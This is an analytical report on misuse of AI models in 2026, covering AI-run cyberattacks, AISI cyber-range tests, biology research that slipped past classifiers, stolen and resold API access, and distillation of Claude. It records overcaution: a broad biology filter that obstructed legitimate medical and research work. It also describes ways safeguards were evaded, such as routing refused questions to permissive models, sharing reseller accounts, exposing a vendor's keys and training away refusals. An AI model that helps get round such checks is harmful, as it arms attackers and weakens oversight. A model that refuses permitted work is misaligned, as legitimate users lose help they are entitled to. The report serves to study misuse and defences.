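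Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw, and did not think the model was Gemini. Its evidence came mostly from the attack code, which had the tidy layout and explanatory notes of a textbook and included an invented severity rating. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. As further evidence that a model found the flaw, Google noted that it came from a mistaken assumption in the tool's logic, a kind of error that traditional scanners tend to miss and language models are fairly good at noticing.

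In September Google described an attack in which a financially motivated attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems, then combined a coding chatbot with prepared instructions for agents. According to CyberInsider, the attacker took less than six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal login details. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that agents also did the planning. SecurityBrief US reports that Google called the new approach "offensive agentic harvesting" and disabled accounts behind several of the campaigns it had found.

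The November report described the most advanced case. Google found a system called exploit_agent on a server that its owner had left exposed. The system attacked software flaws soon after they were patched, because a patch reveals the flaw to attackers and protects only the people who install it. It compared popular web software before and after each patch, worked out the flaw, wrote an attack and launched it. Notes in Russian suggested that the operator spoke the language, and data on the server suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Matthews reported that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

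Google said that the attackers had, for the first time, fully automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, went further and described an attack with no human involved at any stage. The server held stolen data and scripts for exploring networks and guessing passwords, and a person may have run those scripts. Somebody had also built the system and chosen which kinds of website to attack.

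Google also counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI is a plausible cause of the increase, but the count is not evidence of who or what discovered the flaws. AI also produced a lot of unusable output. Two flaws in the programming language PHP were patched on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed attacks on them appeared within days, most of which did not work.

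Public frameworks were spreading quickly by then. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the FBI issued an alert on 13 November about one called ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August against targets including banks, hospitals, governments and energy companies. Google's analysts wrote that such frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". They leave many traces, so defenders who are watching have a better chance of catching them.

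### Familiar techniques at a lower price

One of Anthropic's two qualifications to its September findings is that none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. They relied on stolen passwords, phishing, exposed services and unpatched devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) independently reached the same view. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes it as writing that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

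GTG-10007 found previously unknown flaws in a security product, and the activist used an undocumented flaw to get into at least four websites. Attackers have looked for new flaws for decades, but a website's owner cannot install a patch that does not exist yet. If agents make such discoveries routine, this familiar method will lead to more attacks that ordinary good practice cannot prevent.

Anthropic also cautions that autonomy and severity are separate. It says people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it found. GTG-20006 chose each target by hand and stole military secrets, while the 13 agents that GTG-10007 ran on a schedule mostly downloaded publicly available documents.

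Autonomy can still increase total harm by making many more firms worth attacking, even if each firm loses no more than it would have before. Suppose breaking into a small firm earns a criminal $2,000 on average and takes 40 hours. If the criminal values an hour at $60, the attack costs $2,400 and loses money. With agents that cost $100 to run and leave the criminal only four hours of work, the attack costs $340 and makes a profit of $1,660. These figures are invented, but they illustrate Anthropic's argument that automation makes "previously marginal targets viable".

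The evidence for a general rise in attacks is recent and not entirely consistent. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had seen a surge in the number of flaws software makers were finding, but no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both reports could be accurate, since attackers may have switched to AI without attacking more often overall, or organisations may have taken weeks to report incidents.

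### How the cases compare with the thresholds

OpenAI's High threshold for hacking fits these cases better than it fitted anything from 2024 or 2025. It covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, and the ShinyHunters affiliates and the lone activist each handled as many victims as would once have required a team. It also covers models that automate finding and exploiting useful flaws, as GTG-10007's research programme and exploit_agent did. The part about attacking "reasonably hardened targets" from start to finish fits less well, because many victims had left passwords or keys exposed.

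OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in February 2026, in the middle of the period that Anthropic's cases cover. The attackers in those cases used Claude, so the cases do not test OpenAI's judgement of its own models, but they suggest that OpenAI had a fair idea of what attackers could do with models of that generation. Anthropic had no cyber threshold that the same activity could have crossed.

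None of the cases clearly reached OpenAI's Critical level. That level is for models that can develop zero-day attacks on many well-protected critical systems by themselves, or devise and carry out a new strategy against hardened targets when given a general goal. GTG-10007 came nearest to meeting the first criterion, but its confirmed discoveries were in a few kinds of product, and it tested them in a laboratory. The ShinyHunters affiliates gave their agents general goals, but the strategies were old and the targets were often poorly protected.

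Google DeepMind's original threshold for automated attacks on weakly protected organisations now looks especially well chosen, because it nearly describes exploit_agent. Most of the 2026 cases would probably not meet the company's later standard of severe harm, because each fell far short of a catastrophe.

Anthropic found none of these attackers using Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, and credits safeguards that sharply limit how much the models help hackers. Restricted access to Mythos probably helped too, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. At least one criminal group, GTG-50020, sought a better model, but it failed in more than a dozen attempts to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The cases therefore cover attacks that used weaker models, and only tests can show how much the strongest ones might help attackers.

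### The December tests and a network without defenders

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps.

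Eight months later, models beat a much harder range. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate of 80 per cent would have only about a 7 per cent chance of doing that (0.8¹²), so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher.

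These results come closer to meeting the second part of OpenAI's Critical definition than any known attack of 2026. The models worked out their own route through a fairly well-protected network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The test had no security team watching for intruders. In a real company, staff or monitoring software may notice an intruder, lock the stolen account and disconnect the machine. In the test, an agent could make noise or repeat a failed attempt without being stopped. Even a small chance of being stopped at each step adds up over a long attack. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance of stopping an intruder at each of 32 steps, the intruder would complete all of them about 19 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 32). With a 1 per cent chance at each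 step, the figure would be about 72 per cent. The same model could therefore be a serious danger to a company with weak monitoring but a manageable one to a company that is better prepared.

Defenders also have to react in time. An alert that nobody reads until morning would have done little against a five-hour attack, or against some of the ShinyHunters break-ins, which took only two or three hours. So the test, which has no defenders, is easier than attacking a company with staff on duty around the clock, but perhaps not much easier than attacking a small firm at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

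A setup error also gave the models a head start, and the institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still worked, and a real attacker can try again. However, repeated attempts give OpenAI's monitoring more to detect, and the company applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky.

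In one respect, the test was harder than real life, because the models had to break into one particular network, whereas most criminals can give up on a difficult target and try another. A model that fails against well-run companies can therefore still do a lot of damage elsewhere. The activist behind GTG-50029, for example, may have failed at as many as 28 organisations but still got data from the others.

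Tests on real products suggest that GPT-6 Astra also had limits that Zero Energy did not reveal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that involve finding new flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 63 per cent of the easy ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the top category, Elite.

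## Biological misuse: the first published cases

Developers prepared more thoroughly for biological misuse than for fraud or propaganda, but for years they published almost nothing about whether anyone had attempted it. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases and wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists, several of them in state research programmes, rather than the beginners Anthropic's safeguards were meant to stop. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

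### Safeguards designed for beginners

The safeguards of 2025 were mainly meant to stop novices who want a known weapon. A novice has to ask the model for most of the necessary knowledge, and a safety classifier can recognise those questions.

Anthropic introduced stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described them as a precaution prompted by the model's improving test results. The protections include classifiers that run during a conversation, later monitoring, access controls and security for the model itself. The measures governing the model's answers covered only certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

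OpenAI took a similar step that summer with ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks online. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that OpenAI saw a risk that the agent could meaningfully help novices create biological threats. OpenAI also considered the risk that experts might use it to make, modify or deploy known threats more easily. It expected anyone developing a weapon to need to ask questions repeatedly over weeks or months, which would give its staff time to notice. That expectation is reasonable if each person uses only one account, but several of Anthropic's users had more than one.

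Anthropic concentrated on beginners because its tests indicated that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. By 2026 it could no longer say this of its newest models, so it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that the model could give a malicious actor abilities unavailable anywhere else. The scientists in the five cases used older or weaker models, most of which had narrower or lighter safeguards.

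### Five research projects

| Project and purpose | User | Help from Claude | Safeguard response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus: study changes that could make it more harmful | Scientists planning work at a military institute | None with the blocked application; later, editing | Classifier blocked the application |
| Bird flu: study how it adapts to mammals | Researcher with a credible institution | Data analysis, study design and editing | Only weaker models helped |
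| Orthopoxviruses: study how they evade immunity | Applicant at a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application | Classifier did not block it |
| Venom toxins: develop medicines | Researcher in a state-supported programme | A toxin atlas and design software | Classifier largely allowed it |
| Other toxins: redesign them, mostly for stated medical uses | Researcher in a national programme | Computational work and progress reports | Classifier largely allowed it |

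Anthropic found the chikungunya project in May 2026, when its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. This can help scientists develop vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, and Anthropic was concerned partly because they planned to work at a military research institute.

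The block held, but the project kept using Claude. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to AI models. They banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit the project's research papers or similar outputs, which described the work in less alarming terms. It also wrote much of the software that sent biology questions to more permissive models. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) notes that Anthropic has not named the other model or revealed whether it answered. Anthropic cites the case as evidence that its classifiers work, which is fair for the original application but less so for the project as a whole.

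The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Related viruses have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but do not spread efficiently between people. A version that did could cause a pandemic, but studying how the virus adapts could also help scientists recognise such a version early. The plan was at a very early stage, but the researcher's data suggested that the laboratory probably had samples of the virus.

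All the conversations took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic says the classifiers on its stronger models forced the researcher to use weaker ones. The researcher's behaviour is consistent with this, since they switched to another small model when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. But small models are also cheaper, so the switch doesn't prove that the classifiers were the reason.

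Anthropic calls the help "primarily clerical", which seems to understate it. The researcher used Claude to design studies, interpret results and decide which experiments to prioritise, all of which involve scientific judgement. Anthropic argues more convincingly that neither model could do expert-level biology, so their scientific advice was probably of limited value. That estimate is based on the models' abilities and does not establish how much the researcher's plan improved.

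Opus 5 gave more substantial help to the applicant whose application concerned orthopoxviruses, which include the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. In about an hour, it drafted the whole application, including the main hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and contingency plans. The classifier did not intervene because the application was explicitly about weakening a virus. Gounder described the project as an effort to help such viruses evade immune defences, the opposite of its stated aim. But the underlying knowledge could serve either purpose, which is why Anthropic considered the project dual-use.

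Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a lot of work, but probably only a small part of a research project's total. If, hypothetically, an application normally takes one month and the experiments take three years, eliminating the whole month would shorten the project by less than 3 per cent. A good experimental plan could save more time by avoiding failed experiments, but someone would still have to do the laboratory work.

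The case also shows a limit of Fable 5's protection. When Fable's classifier detects a restricted biology question, it passes the question to Opus 5, the model that wrote this application. Users lose the stronger model's abilities, but they may still get considerable help with dual-use work.

The two toxin researchers had the least trouble with the classifier. One compiled an atlas of venom toxins and built software to generate and improve similar molecules, with the stated goal of developing painkillers and antidepressants. Some of the starting material could also lead to paralysing agents. The other worked on several toxins and a protein from a dangerous virus, and asked Claude to be vague in quarterly progress reports about what these were. The request may have been meant to hide something dangerous, or simply to protect unpublished research.

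Anthropic's classifier restricts information that could give novices access to known, potentially catastrophic weapons. Anthropic had not designed it to stop either of these projects, in which researchers were designing new compounds. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service.

### Evidence of research, not of a weapon

Volz reported the cases for The New York Times in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. "Blocked" is generous, because Claude helped with the projects for days or weeks before Anthropic closed the accounts. The phrase "biological weapons" also needs caution, because none of the cases includes a known weapon, a plan to release one or a stated wish to harm people. Anthropic writes that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat made possible by Claude.

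Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the report before publication, told Volz that the users were "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Anthropic's Jacob Klein said that gain-of-function work at a military institution was concerning, but that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, offered Gounder innocent explanations for much of what looked suspicious. The pathogens in the cases already threaten public health in parts of the world, so scientists have good reasons to study them. Armed forces, including the US military, also research infectious diseases to protect their troops. People who hide their access to Claude may want to keep a weapons programme secret, or they may want the best tools for their careers. Another expert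 told Gounder anonymously that the cases could involve legitimate scientists getting around geographic restrictions to get the same help as their American and European colleagues.

Anthropic's own search partly supports this innocent explanation. Its staff examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic did not say how many or describe them.

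Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of the 35 projects were harmless and that all 35 groups had to hide their location to use Claude. Treating hidden access as a warning sign would then flag six harmless projects for every worrying one. Such a sign can be weak when most people who hide their location are doing civilian work. The search also began with institutions that already concerned Anthropic, so its results don't show how common risky research is among biologists who use Claude.

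Anthropic answers that skilled weapons developers would make their work look harmless, and might even hide its purpose from their own scientists. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. This is a good reason not to trust an innocent-looking conversation completely, but an innocent appearance is not evidence of guilt. Treating it as a possible sign of a professional, while treating open malice as a sign of an amateur, would mean that no conversation with Claude could clear a user of suspicion.

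Investigators therefore need evidence from elsewhere. Koblentz recommends examining a scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and whether the country has an active weapons programme. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions because exposing scientists who may be innocent could harm them. That was reasonable, but outside experts cannot make these checks without the names. In the chikungunya case, however, Anthropic shared its findings with governments, which may have the necessary intelligence.

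### Why experts fit the beginner model badly

A beginner reveals what they don't know by asking about it, but an experienced virologist may already know the dangerous parts and ask Claude only to analyse data or improve a paragraph. Each of the virologist's requests can be identical to one from a vaccine researcher, even if the project as a whole is worrying.

Scientists quoted in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* warn against assuming that chatbots make biological weapons easy to produce, because creating a viable virus takes equipment, specialist knowledge and repeated hands-on work. This is more reassuring about a beginner with a chatbot than about a virologist with a high-containment laboratory, although the virologist also needs less help from the model.

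Developers had considered expert users from the start, but the safeguards that the scientists in these five cases encountered were aimed mainly at beginners. The cases come closest to the Medium level in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which did not require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's newer threshold for expert teams concerns help that could replace a world-leading specialist, and Claude did not clearly provide that in any of the cases.

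OpenAI's assumption about time also fits some cases better than others. The bird flu researcher used Claude for weeks, long enough for monitoring to detect a pattern. The orthopoxvirus applicant needed only an hour, on an account shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers. The account's users exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, so an investigator would first have had to separate the applicant's requests from everyone else's.

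### The beginners at OpenAI

Anthropic chose its five cases as illustrations, so they do not show that beginners are rare. OpenAI's nearest evidence is about people who better fit the beginner model, but it became public through journalists. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Pearl (2026), *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, OpenAI had detected or otherwise learned of hundreds of users who asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Most of the questions were about poisons.

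ChatGPT gave some of these users instructions that a high school student could follow, and biology and terrorism experts later judged some of its answers accurate enough to be deadly. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the newspaper that it refers such questions to law enforcement when it considers them a credible real-world danger.

These reports suggest that OpenAI was right to worry about novices. But many people ask about poisons out of curiosity, and even accurate instructions do not provide the materials or skill needed to follow them. A poison that could kill one person would also cause harm on a far smaller scale than the safety frameworks address. The published accounts identify no attack that resulted from the answers.

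The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after release. Executives reportedly also told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could hinder health researchers.

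OpenAI has since reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many, if any, concerned biology. Google's threat reports concentrate on hacking and influence operations. Neither company appears to have published biological case studies comparable to Anthropic's.

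### Should biologists have to prove who they are?

Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that a classifier cannot reliably judge a scientist's intentions. Blocking the work may prevent a new medicine, while allowing it may help someone make a new toxic agent. Anthropic therefore argues that the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. It would keep filters for the most dangerous content, vet users and their institutions, and retain enough data to investigate misuse.

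Fable 5 launched with a broad filter that obstructed much legitimate work. People who asked about symptoms or laboratory results could be switched to a weaker model. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter and reported about 85 per cent fewer of these switches in testing. Most of the improvement was for patients, students and medical staff. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

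Those restrictions cover some of the work that produces vaccines and medicines. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A filter strict enough to stop the venom project could also stop research that would lead to another drug like captopril. In *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, a biomedical researcher asks whether models could find a way to recognise good intentions. A conversation alone rarely contains enough evidence for that.

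Verification gives Anthropic some of the missing evidence. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals more permissive safeguards on several models. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported the first enrolments in a programme the company was setting up with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos-class models. For researchers who qualify, verified access is clearly better than a filter that treats them all as possible weapons makers.

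OpenAI has taken a similar approach with GPT-Rosalind, a biology model it introduced in April 2026. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) promises trusted public-interest institutions access that OpenAI will monitor and can withdraw. The approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research as the US government defines it. Even a scientist with excellent credentials could therefore be unable to use the programme for work like the chikungunya project.

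That exclusion is sensible because a person's name and employer are much easier to verify than the purpose of their work. Biopreparat is a problem for verification as well as for classifiers, since a real scientist at a real institute may not know what the research is for. Companies also have to decide which institutions to trust. OpenAI's plan invites defence-science organisations to participate, whereas a link to a military institute made Anthropic more suspicious of the chikungunya project. The difference presumably depends on which government is involved.

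Weber thinks that is the right basis for a decision. He told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea were continuing to develop prohibited biological weapons, and that AI companies must therefore deny their researchers access to these models. This is a serious argument because the possible harm is so severe. But a ban would also exclude many civilian scientists, who, judging by the 30-day search, do most of the biology that Anthropic found at such institutions, and who would still have a strong reason to seek hidden access.

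Verifying users at sign-up would do little to prevent such access unless the company could also tell who was behind later requests. It would do even less if another company's model answered whatever Claude refused, as the operator of the chikungunya platform intended. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts but warned that its efforts were voluntary. No US policy requires developers to evaluate their models for biological risks to national security, so a competitor can leave the same work unrestricted.

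## Stolen, resold and copied models

Most safeguards assume that one identifiable customer is using one developer's model under that developer's rules. Checking a biologist's credentials, for example, helps only if the person who passed the check is the one using the model. In many of the 2026 cases, the assumption was false. Hackers ran attacks through strangers' accounts, scientists in barred countries got access through resellers, and, according to Anthropic, Chinese AI companies collected millions of Claude's answers to train their own models.

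### From a leaked key to a paying stranger

A program usually reaches a model through an API key, a secret code that identifies which customer to bill. Anyone with the key can use it. Customers accidentally leak keys in public code, phone apps and websites. Criminals constantly search those places, and they also steal keys and login sessions with malware or take them from companies they have already broken into.

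Security companies call the theft of access to AI models LLMJacking. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that its Mandiant staff investigated. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Google also saw criminals beginning to specialise, with some breaking in and others running gateways that pool and resell the stolen access. Techzine describes a similar supply chain, discovered by Pillar Security, in which criminals found exposed AI services, checked that they worked and sold access to them. Decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

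False accounts are another source of access to AI models. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers linked to China had tried to use a program that automatically registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. Another Chinese group used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) explains that criminals also resell free trial credits. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes one reseller that used free credits worth $100 per account to offer several Claude models at 5 to 15 per cent of the official price.

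A $100 credit resold at 10 per cent of its face value brings in $10, so a reseller who wants $10,000 a month needs about 1,000 new accounts, which is practical only if software creates them. Stolen keys save the reseller this work but cost the victim far more than the thief earns. At 5 to 15 per cent of face value, $1 million of stolen usage would sell for $50,000 to $150,000.

Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, a summary of Google's September findings, reports that prices for compromised accounts and credentials more than doubled during 2026. Morris also reports growing demand, which would explain the rise. Better security may also have made stolen access scarcer, and the price alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

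### What buyers get, and what they risk

According to Anthropic, criminals who steal AI credentials can resell them, run their own work at the victim's expense, and hide behind the victim's name. The activist who attacked European political parties used stolen credentials to run a month-long campaign. Resellers also provide access to people in China, Russia and other countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Some of these customers are presumably programmers with ordinary jobs, so buying resold access is weak evidence of a harmful purpose.

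Resellers can also defraud their customers. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent requests to a different model, so customers wrongly believed they were using Claude with Anthropic's safeguards. The group's software also stole customers' real Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

GTG-50020 targeted companies that build on AI models. This Russian-speaking group had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. Then it tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into exposing the vendor's keys for several developers' models. The group used the stolen keys to continue its attacks on that vendor and others, and in about four days it tried a similar method on roughly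 30 AI companies.

The group's stated goal was to reach the unreleased Claude model, but it never did, so the controls on that model held. The existing models were easier to reach because the vendor held working keys for them. Anthropic says the group never got into Anthropic's own systems, but a developer cannot protect a key that a customer stores badly.

### Why bans often fail to last

Losing one account to a ban matters little to someone who has thousands. According to Anthropic, the Chinese technology company Alibaba accessed Claude through two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

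Spreading requests over many accounts also makes each account look ordinary. In one ten-day period, the Chinese AI company Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 accounts. That averages about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day, which is light use even for one person. The requests were probably spread unevenly, but investigators who looked at a typical account would have found little evidence of misuse. Alibaba's traffic was much more concentrated, peaking at nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

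Resellers also put multiple customers on the same account, such as the one the orthopoxvirus applicant shared. Banning a reseller's account temporarily cuts off all of its customers without identifying the dangerous one. If the reseller was using a stolen key, the ban also disrupts the legitimate owner's business.

Replacing a stolen key does not always keep thieves out. Some criminals set up websites that offered discounted access to several models and persuaded visitors to install malicious software. The software kept looking for new login sessions, so when a victim reset a compromised account, the criminals could steal the new credentials too.

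Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all those accounts together. It can also require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends looking for the network infrastructure that resellers use. These measures make it more expensive for a network to replace the many accounts it loses. They are less effective against the use of stolen keys, because a key's real owner would pass any identity check.

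### Several models in one operation

People who lose access to one model can use another, and many already combine several. In the dating fraud GTG-15001, the smaller model that was used alongside Claude also rated the attractiveness of faces and moderated photographs. An image-editing model produced portraits of the invented people. Each company could see only its own part, and a request for a portrait looks harmless. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies so that they could act on their parts.

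Groups in OpenAI's cases also used other developers' models. The "Peer Review" group used Llama alongside ChatGPT, and China's cyber special operations relied heavily on Chinese models. ChatGPT's refusal to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister may therefore have done little to protect the target.

This complicates capability thresholds, which are based on what one company's model can do. If an attacker uses a closely guarded model for harmless-looking analysis and a less restricted one for whatever the first refuses, testing either model alone will underestimate what the attacker can do with both. The developers could test the models together, but they would still have no control over a model that the attacker runs privately.

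### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation uses a strong "teacher" model's answers to train a "student" model. Developers routinely do this legitimately, often to make a smaller and cheaper version of their own model. The dispute is over companies that distil a rival's model without permission.

Safety frameworks deal with theft mainly through security for model weights, the files that hold a trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the original without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. Morris reports one such theft, in which attackers took a proprietary model from a healthcare organisation, along with drug research. A company can also copy a model without its weights by distilling it, which means training another model on its answers. This takes a great many answers, which the company can collect through the same false accounts and resellers that hackers use.

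Anthropic says it has found unauthorised distillation by seven Chinese companies since February 2026. It gives the total number of exchanges (requests and their answers) for five of them, and the daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
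| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The first two averages assume that the companies were active on all 92 days. Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek's total is lower than Moonshot's but covers only two weeks, and its daily rate was more than three times as high. All the counts and attributions are Anthropic's own. The counts don't measure how much ability each company copied, because some exchanges produced training material while many of Zhipu's only cleaned up material it had already collected.

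Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to train three versions of its Qwen model, and also used Claude to help build its systems for developing models. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect customers' conversations. A programmer who buys cheap access may therefore be unknowingly helping to train a rival model.

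#### When Kimi was Claude

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers. Moonshot's customers believed they were using its Kimi model. One of them, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, loaded surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau thought they were using DeepSeek.

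These people had chosen a Chinese model but were actually using an American one, so Anthropic's investigators could read what they sent. This gave Anthropic evidence of surveillance it would otherwise have missed, but it also exposed the personal data of people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic says that Xiaomi saved its users' conversations and replayed them through Claude, sending Anthropic the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of people. Safety frameworks do not address this kind of privacy harm, although it is one of the few harms from distillation that had already happened when Anthropic published its report.

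#### What Google found

Google's first detailed account, published by its Threat Intelligence Group in February 2026, described smaller-scale attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to copy Gemini's abilities. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning.

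By September, some campaigns had exceeded 100 million prompts and used thousands of compromised or fraudulent accounts, according to Morris. That is a thousand times the earlier figure for prompts. Google's improved ability to link accounts to a single campaign may explain part of the difference, but Anthropic's figures for Alibaba are of the same order. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that Chinese developers were now copying Google's newest models. Two people familiar with internal discussions said Google DeepMind was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further defences.

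### Does the ability arrive without the safeguards?

Anthropic's safety argument is that a distilled model gains Claude's abilities, but Claude's safeguards "do not transfer". This is plainly true of some safeguards, such as classifiers, account checks and investigators, which are separate from the model's answers and can't be reproduced by training on them.

A student trained on a representative sample of Claude's conversations might learn to refuse some of the same requests, because the sample would include refusals. But a company that wants a better programming model will choose examples of good programming, and has little reason to keep the refusals. The student's developer can add its own safeguards, but if it publishes the weights, anyone who runs the model can leave out the classifiers and try to train away the refusals.

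A teacher model's safeguards limit, to some extent, the dangerous abilities a student can gain through distillation. If Claude refuses to explain how to attack a computer network, the refusal contains no method to copy. The Zhipu case supports this. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic says Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the attempt so much that Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

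Anthropic answers that general reasoning carries over. Its own research found that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. This is plausible, because a student model may make better use of the biology in its earlier training data once it has learned to reason and plan. But Anthropic gives no test scores with the claim, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect is.

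They would also need to know what the student could have done without the copied answers. Alibaba and DeepSeek are capable developers and might have reached the same level by themselves some months later. In that case, distillation would only make the danger arrive sooner. That could still matter, because defenders would have less time to fix software or improve their monitoring.

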